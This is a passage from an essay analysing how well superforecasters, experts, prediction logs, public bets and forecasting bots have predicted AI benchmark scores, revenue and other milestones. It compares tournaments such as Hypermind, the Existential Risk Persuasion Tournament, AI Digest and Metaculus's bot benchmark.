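Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. They had little to gain, since each benchmark had a $5,000 pool for all four years and 60 to 70 entrants, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a forecast curve could be. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU interval would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

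Steinhardt paid a second group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. This team of forecasters had a strong record and an interest in AI. It was better paid than the first group, at a high hourly rate, and had no limit on its forecast curves. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026. Low pay and a bad interface therefore can't explain most of the surprise.

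### A better second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU as of June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Metaculus's crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did best on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

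One entrant in Hypermind's contest suggested that its chart of current scores led uninformed forecasters to make lower forecasts. He had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

Two benchmarks are too few to rank platforms, and Metaculus wasn't always so close. In August 2023, its median forecast for the best MATH score by the end of 2024 was 88.9%, and the actual best score was 94.8%. The forecast was still too low, but the error was much smaller than the one in Hypermind's first year. Metaculus's newer AI Pathways Tournament can't yet add much to this record because it stays open until January 2031.

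Steinhardt also ranked machine-learning experts above superforecasters. His low opinion of researchers in the first year came from hallway conversations. In the second year he assessed different people, who had written formal forecasts and could earn a little money for accuracy. He thought the extra effort probably explained some of the difference between the two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless concludes from his results that researchers had improved their calibration by the second year.

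### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those experts had entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In a fourth stage they could revise their forecasts again.

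The pay was much better than in most contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 222* advertised $2,000 to $10,000 for about three hours a week over a few months. If the work took 50 hours, that was $40 to $200 an hour, but some participants found it took much longer than they had expected. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised to award accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030 once the answers were known. They used reciprocal scoring for later dates and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

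The prizes for persuasion produced little agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format. One said his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

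In 2025 the institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

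| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster would average 50%, because results would be higher than expected about as often as lower. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

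The release of Minerva around the time the first forecasts were due explains part of the gap. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts than the superforecasters had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts a lot, but they were still too low.

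### Did the experts know more, or just expect more?

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The experts did worse on green technology, where they were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

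Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. If so, their lead on the four AI results isn't evidence that they understood AI better, and it would disappear if AI progress were slow.

The experts may also have been unusual for their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about advanced AI. A typical AI researcher in 2022 might well have given lower forecasts.

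Individual participants did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, and both algorithms do well on such questions. A superforecaster who learned from them that change is usually slow would do badly at forecasting a benchmark where the record had just risen sevenfold.

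Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that among the participants, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what other participants would say, which reciprocal scoring rewards, but their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They did worse than experts at forecasting AI benchmarks.

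The institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had correlations close to zero with all their estimates of long-term risks, so these results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

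### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute started a standing panel in June 2025 to ask new questions every month instead of waiting for another tournament. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. On numeric questions, each person gives their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts.

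Even if Open Philanthropy's whole two-year grant for the panel had gone to the experts, each would have received only about $130 per monthly survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so this could still be good pay by the standards of forecasting contests.

Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but some results are already in or can only move further from the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with events up to October 2026. He writes about advanced AI and sits on the panel himself. In the table, LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The time horizon, which the evaluator METR measures, is the length of task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length means how long a skilled human would take:

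| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | Below 23% by the end of 2026 (average panellist) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
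| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics were furthest off. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems, and Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

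The 60% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16 if the question resolves Yes, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But a yes/no question with a deadline 15 years away doesn't show how badly people misjudged the timing, so organisers often ask about several dates.

The panellists may have overestimated the growth in AI use at work, even though their forecast of the share was too low. Murphy and colleagues told them that AI assisted 2% of work hours in November 2024, based on an early version of a study. The revised version put the figure at about 4.1%, with a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Forecasters who expected 4% a year later were therefore predicting that the share would double. If the later figure of 5.7% is comparable with the revised one, the share grew by only about 40%.

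Scoring a long-range question early also makes forecasters look too pessimistic. A record set in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that one was too high until 2030. Even if half the panel's forecasts were too low and half too high, nearly all those proven wrong by October 2026 would be too low. But this bias can't explain the results for the end of 2025, or why so many forecasts failed so early.

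Forecasters also got some things right. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were within his interval and two were much too slow. If his intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's questions do, he should have expected two or three misses, so only the direction of the misses suggests bias.

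### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI experts underestimated it less. The gap between superforecasters and experts was smaller on the panel than in the XPT. Murphy and colleagues say the two groups largely agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Experts expected clearly more progress than the public on FrontierMath, where the median member of the public predicted a score of 50% by 2030.

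Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts as groups, though individuals disagreed widely. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI company leaders' hype. He now thinks he should have been more optimistic about the pace.

Todd concludes that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that events they expected in six months took between six and 18. The upper end is three times as long as predicted, which is not a small error. The experts' error on FrontierMath was larger. They expected AI to score 75% after about five years, but it passed that score within about 15 months, more than four times as fast.

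This comparison with company leaders is less reliable than the one between superforecasters and experts. The panel's members answered the same questions and gave numbers that anyone can score. Company leaders chose what to predict and when, and they rarely gave probabilities. Someone who selected different statements from them could reach a different verdict. Leaders can also influence the outcome and see unreleased models, so they should do better than outsiders on questions about the next six months.

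There is a better record for *AI 2027*, a very aggressive forecast by the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, with many numbers along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with their own scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised this to about 75% in July 2026. At the revised pace, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 16. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

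Lifland and Kokotajlo's result is good evidence against the claim that everybody underestimates AI. But it doesn't show that *AI 2027* was a well-calibrated forecast, because the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

### One error or many?

A long list of missed benchmarks can make forecasters look worse than they were, because one wrong judgement can cause several misses. Todd explains that his early forecasts were too low mainly because he didn't know whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He placed many of them halfway between the old trend and the new one, so several missed when the new trend continued.

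The four AI results from the XPT show how much dependence between questions can matter. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. That would be strong evidence for trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI, because the experts would have given the combined result about 65 times as high a probability. But suppose that all four depended only on how quickly language models improved, and that a pace fast enough for the Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the medal, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts, so the experts' probability would be only about four times as high.

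The truth is somewhere in between, because a model can be good at reading and bad at mathematics. Even the larger probability for the superforecasters is low enough to suggest that their forecasts were flawed. The evidence that the superforecasters did much worse than the experts is weaker.

The same surprise can also appear in more than one contest. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both included questions on MATH and MMLU, and Minerva's jump in June 2022 affected the forecasts in both. Counting periods therefore makes more sense than counting questions. Forecasters in 2021 expected too little progress on MATH and MMLU by mid-2022, those in late 2022 expected too little by 2024 and 2025, and those in 2025 expected too little by 2026. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, three underestimates in a row would happen one time in eight. The size of the errors makes a lasting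 bias more likely than this suggests, but three periods aren't enough to show that the next forecasts will also be too low. Forecasts in Metaculus's 2020 tournament showed no such bias on benchmarks two years ahead.

Forecasters have mostly been too low on language-model benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. They were about right on the wider economy and too high on how well models resist altered pictures. Steinhardt found that overestimate worrying because he considered this resistance a measure of safety.

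One likely cause is that people extend trends by adding percentage points when scores are low. Todd realised that when a score rose from 2% to 4%, he had expected the next gains to be about two percentage points each. On many benchmarks, the share of problems solved grows by a roughly constant factor at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is better compared with a rise from 10% to 20%. Growth has to slow as scores approach 100%, but a forecaster who adds percentage points will be too low for most of the rise. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

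The 2026 review of AI forecasting recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. These tournaments would provide more evidence than the panels have so far, but if many of the questions depend on the same few models, they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

### Were unpaid forecasters any worse?

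None of these contests randomly assigned some people to forecast without pay, so they can't show how payment affected accuracy. The XPT included a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But they differed from the participants in skill, experience and time spent on the questions, as well as in what they could earn.

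Steinhardt's second year offers a closer comparison because Hypermind and Metaculus asked the same questions about MATH and MMLU, and only Hypermind seems to have offered money for the answers. Hypermind's forecasters, who also had a month longer, did better than Metaculus's on MATH and much worse on MMLU. This is weak evidence about pay, since there were only two questions and the crowds and interfaces differed, but it gives no sign that the prize improved forecasts.

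The panel's forecasts of FrontierMath scores also look poor compared with the unpaid AI Digest survey, whose median respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, seven months after that survey closed, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The unpaid respondents chose to take part because they followed AI closely. While their survey was open, OpenAI also announced a score far above the previous record. Epoch AI's tests later gave much lower scores for OpenAI's models, which may have led the panel to expect less. Unpaid forecasters who follow AI closely can be too cautious as well. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes predictions that its author made in mid-January 2026, and by early March the one about time horizons on software tasks already seemed clearly too low.

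## What does public logging of predictions achieve without prizes?

Public prediction logs reward accuracy with reputation instead of prize money. Forecasters can cite a good record, but a bad one also stays public under their names unless they entered anonymously. The AI Digest surveys are the logs most like a tournament, because everyone answers the same questions and the organisers publish a ranking.

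### The 2025 survey

The organisers recruited through X, a monthly newsletter and their own networks. Binksmith and colleagues note that some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. The respondents were therefore an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, 73% of the 421 said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

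Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
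| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath median was more accurate than most of the forecasts behind it. The median was about 30 points too low among people who responded before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who responded afterwards. Pooling the two groups happened to give a median of 40%. With more early respondents, the survey would have looked too pessimistic about AI progress in mathematics.

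Some of the other errors began with outdated starting values from the organisers. They told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. The starting value for the revenue question used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the year-end figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from that base would have given about $22 billion, still far too low.

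Many respondents also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would report.

Some respondents took little care, forecasting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. The number of respondents also fell from 380 on the first question to 317 on the last. Still, those who gave 80% intervals were fairly well calibrated. Across the seven numeric questions, about 77% of their intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Seven outcomes are too few to conclude much from this, however many people forecast them.

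Another unpaid survey found much worse overconfidence. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Before any question resolved, he could see that many of the intervals were too narrow. On a question about programming contests, at most half of the intervals could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Only a little over a third of the AI Digest respondents chose to give intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

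People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). AI Futures Project cautiously takes accurate benchmark forecasts as a sign that the world is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. The similar scores weaken that inference, because the same reasoning would also put the world on track for the later dates.

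### Reputation, and an organiser who stayed anonymous

The leaderboard ranks 413 people, with scores from about −6 to 2. Both timeline groups averaged close to zero, so the scores presumably compare respondents with one another. AI Futures Project reports separate ranks for the 138 people who forecast before o3 and the 275 who forecast after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, came 41st overall but eighth among the early forecasters. Snapshot prize contests have a single cut-off, so they avoid the problem of ranking early and late forecasters together.

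Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and ruled on the questions, promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard, so he couldn't win public credit through his own rulings. He still had a conflict of interest, because two of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th and 16th. In most rulings he had little room to favor them, because he only had to look up a published score.

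The exception was the question about OpenAI's danger rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the organisers had once expected to rule ambiguous. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance that it would raise its model autonomy rating, and both happened. The average Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but it improves to 0.14 if the disputed Yes is excluded.

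Reputation probably affects forecasters differently depending on how well known they are. An unknown forecaster gains a lot from an extreme forecast that comes true and loses little from one that doesn't, whereas a well-known forecaster has more reason to stay close to the consensus. Anonymous entry makes extreme forecasts even less risky if people can reveal their names after seeing the results. The AI Digest results don't show how large these effects are, because nobody randomly assigned respondents to be named or anonymous.

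### What one forecaster learned

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reviewed her own entries on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had submitted them on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and came third. Her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low for revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. She felt she had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, expecting too little of benchmarks and too much of AI's practical usefulness, but she couldn't check because she hadn't written those predictions down.

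Her third place also shows that rank is a poor measure of absolute accuracy. She missed the revenue figure by almost half, as did the median respondent.

Cotra found the error more easily than its cause, because she had a record of her forecast but had to reconstruct how she got it. She first thought she had misread the question as being about total revenue in 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. The question was about December's revenue multiplied by 12. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting value by a growth rate, so the misreading wouldn't have mattered.

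Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but five times $30.5 billion is about $150 billion. By July 2026, Anthropic's yearly revenue rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Together, the two companies had almost reached her median five months early, and the $150 billion implied by her description now looks more accurate than the median she logged.

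### The 2026 survey and early results

The second AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026, and most of its questions depend on values at the end of December. Lifland is again the final judge. The new criteria explicitly cover changes in how others measure AI. For example, one question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. If Epoch AI revises the method, Lifland will use its latest official scores, adjust them or declare the question ambiguous, according to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The top score was 154 in January. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169, and traders in March thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range.

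Another question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, is about how fast the time horizon grows rather than how high it gets. It will switch to METR's new set of tasks if METR replaces the old one. That precaution was sensible, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. A model released in February was estimated to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, but the shortage of hard tasks left a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After the February result, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours on Planned Obsolescence, and doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure it.

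In August she scored ten other predictions for 2026. She had given five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. Of the easier tasks, she judged that AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple two-hour game. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it hadn't yet made a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper. If she is well calibrated, four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should happen by the end of the year, so this count doesn't yet show a bias. Her impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

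When a log has loose criteria, the result depends heavily on the grader, as with the prediction about a mathematics paper. Cotra had decided that AI had met this prediction, but several people objected that AI systems still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls the case ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". A tournament organiser would have had to resolve the prediction as Yes or No, or leave it unscored.

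### Who picks the claims, and who grades them?

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. The ten predictions made in 2025 included two hits and five partial hits, so their hit rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partial hits are counted.

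The forecasters grade themselves, and the lead author has invested in AI companies since 2013 (Benaich, 2026, *State of AI Report 2026*). *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree. One prediction graded as a hit was that a new kind of image model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. The model had about a fifth of the parameters and scored slightly lower. Another such prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's top hits. Part of the evidence given is a song that reached number 27 in Germany. According to a note, the 2024 edition broadened the wording of a third hit, about AI companies and chipmakers, although the team promises never to edit a prediction. Counting these three as misses would lower the strict hit rate to 43%.

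Even a strictly scored hit rate would be hard to interpret, because the predictions have no stated probabilities. If a typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, a 48% hit rate would be impressive. But some hits were predictions that little would change, such as that no competitor would make a meaningful dent in the chipmaker NVIDIA's position.

People who grade their own predictions don't always choose the most flattering method. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* by averaging over categories. Using individual predictions instead would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse measure.

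Outsiders can grade other people's claims instead, but then they also choose which claims to grade. The website AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In September 2026, its page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions, of which five had settled and only one had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Extreme claims attract attention, so we should expect a low hit rate among the loudest ones, and the list isn't evidence that 80% of AI forecasts are wrong. The list had been one claim longer in August, and with only five verdicts, adding or removing a single settled claim can change the hit rate by more than ten percentage points.

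The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions from three people who write about rapid AI progress, and its verdicts are more generous. It confirms a prediction that big technology companies would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 by counting the entire cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It also confirms the vague claim that the national security establishment would get "heavily involved". It leaves undecided a prediction that AI would raise researchers' productivity by 50% to 200%, although it cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Its hit rate excludes undecided claims, so unfavourable evidence can go uncounted.

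Even experts often make vague predictions. A university team checked 65 published predictions about AI and law for 2025, which it split into 141 claims. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that the predictions had no probabilities, deadlines or criteria, and that many were almost impossible to get wrong. Splitting them also affects the hit rate, because an expert who puts four safe claims in one sentence gets four hits.

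A public log can still be scored incorrectly. In October 2026, World Monitor (2026), which forecasts world events, withdrew the figures on its public scorecard after an audit found that it had counted some forecasts more than once and scored others at a different probability from the one it first published.

### Public bets

A bet forces two people to agree on exact terms and gives both a reason to check the result. But a record of bets can't show whether forecasters are accurate in general. Each bet has one winner and one loser, so a record that included both sides would always have a 50% hit rate.

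The only correct prediction in the AI Forecast Ledger came from a public bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a 2022 summary of their positions, Christiano put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but a forecast of 16% has a Brier penalty of 0.71 when the event happens. The ledger counts his forecast as correct because it records only which side he took.

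Forecasters may also have good financial reasons to refuse bets on when advanced AI will arrive. In a comment on Cotra's 2026 forecasts, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, provided that the terms were good for both sides compared with investing or borrowing the money. Suppose the reader pays Cotra $1,000 now and she repays $2,000 in four years unless AI has transformed the economy by then. If she instead borrowed $1,000 from a bank at 8%, she would owe $1,360 after four years whatever happened. The bet is cheaper on average only if she thinks the chance of such a transformation is above 32%. Someone who gives it a 25% chance, which is high by most standards, should refuse. Not betting therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is insincere.

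### What a fair comparison with paid contests would need

The AI Digest medians can't be compared directly with forecasts from prize contests and paid panels, because the people, questions and dates all differed. Comparisons can mislead even when the questions are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected a METR time horizon of about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours. Most of that gap may come from definitions, since the institute asked about tasks that AI completes 80% of the time and Cotra's forecast was for tasks that it completes half the time.

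Differences between crowds make it hard to isolate the effect of prizes, even when the questions are identical. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* repeated the AI Digest questions, apparently also without a prize. In February 2025, its crowds of eight to 15 people came closer to the actual results than the AI Digest median on Cybench, with a forecast of 70.3%, and on OSWorld, with 70.8%. Their FrontierMath forecast of 65.7% was much further off than AI Digest's, and their revenue forecast of $16.3 billion was wrong by almost the same amount. Two unpaid groups can therefore differ by 25 points on a single benchmark, so a gap of that size between a paid and an unpaid group wouldn't be evidence about pay.

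A fair test would randomly assign people to compete for money, to appear by name on a leaderboard, or to forecast anonymously without a prize. All three groups would need the same questions, starting values and deadline, and the person judging the answers shouldn't know which group made which forecast. The groups also shouldn't see each other's forecasts. When Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

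The test would also need far more than eleven questions, since reliably detecting even a steady ten-point difference in accuracy can take about 270 independent questions. The organisers would have to keep scoring people who stopped answering, such as by carrying their last forecasts forward or filling gaps with a fixed default. Otherwise, the paid group could look worse merely because the prize kept careless forecasters from dropping out.

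## What changes when AI systems enter the contests?

Metaculus has run prize tournaments for bots since 2024, first as the AI Forecasting Benchmark and now as FutureEval. Each season has 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes each. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions, so the results are noisier, but developers find out within weeks whether a change to their bot helped.

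AI is only one of 17 subjects in the seasonal tournaments. Questions in early 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A typical bot searches the news, gives the question and what it finds to a language model, and combines several of the model's answers into one forecast.

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* lists the main rules without explaining them, but most of the reasons are easy to infer. No human may be in the loop, which stops a skilled forecaster from correcting a bot's worst answers and collecting its prize. Each user can win money with only one bot. Duplicate accounts would be a bigger problem here than in a human contest because programs are easy to copy.

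Developers must share their code or describe how their bot works, and let Metaculus inspect the code. Without inspection, Metaculus could hardly tell a bot's forecast from one a person had typed in. Bots must also explain their reasoning with every forecast, which makes it harder to pass off copied numbers as the bot's own work. Prizewinners must fill in a survey about their methods, so they can't keep their technique entirely secret.

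### Ten professionals against ten bots

Ten of Metaculus's best human forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026 they answered 99 of 297. Metaculus puts together a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is a Peer score with the two teams as the only entrants:

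head-to-head score = 100 × (ln of the bots' probability for the outcome − ln of the Pros' probability for it)

If the bots gave an event a 70% chance, the Pros gave it 80% and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −13.4. Their averages so far are as follows:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
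| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

The summer interval is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. A score of −0.26 means the bots typically gave it 69.8%.

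The 0.26-point gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better, but the summer results are compatible with a real lead of about six points for either side. Combining the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about one point, with a margin of error of three points. The bots have clearly improved since early 2025, but it is still uncertain which team is better.

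The best individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. This comparison slightly favours the bots, because the luckiest of 274 bots will look better than it is. In the spring, the Pros' team did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros may have had help from AI, since *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that they use language models.

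### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the combined forecast had a head-to-head score of −12.08. The pattern had been similar in the spring. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until scores levelled off at about 50 bots.

In the earlier example of copying the crowd, the average of three forecasts of 80%, 60% and 30% beat the average forecaster's Brier score by 0.042 whatever happened. That number is the variance of the three forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule:

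squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

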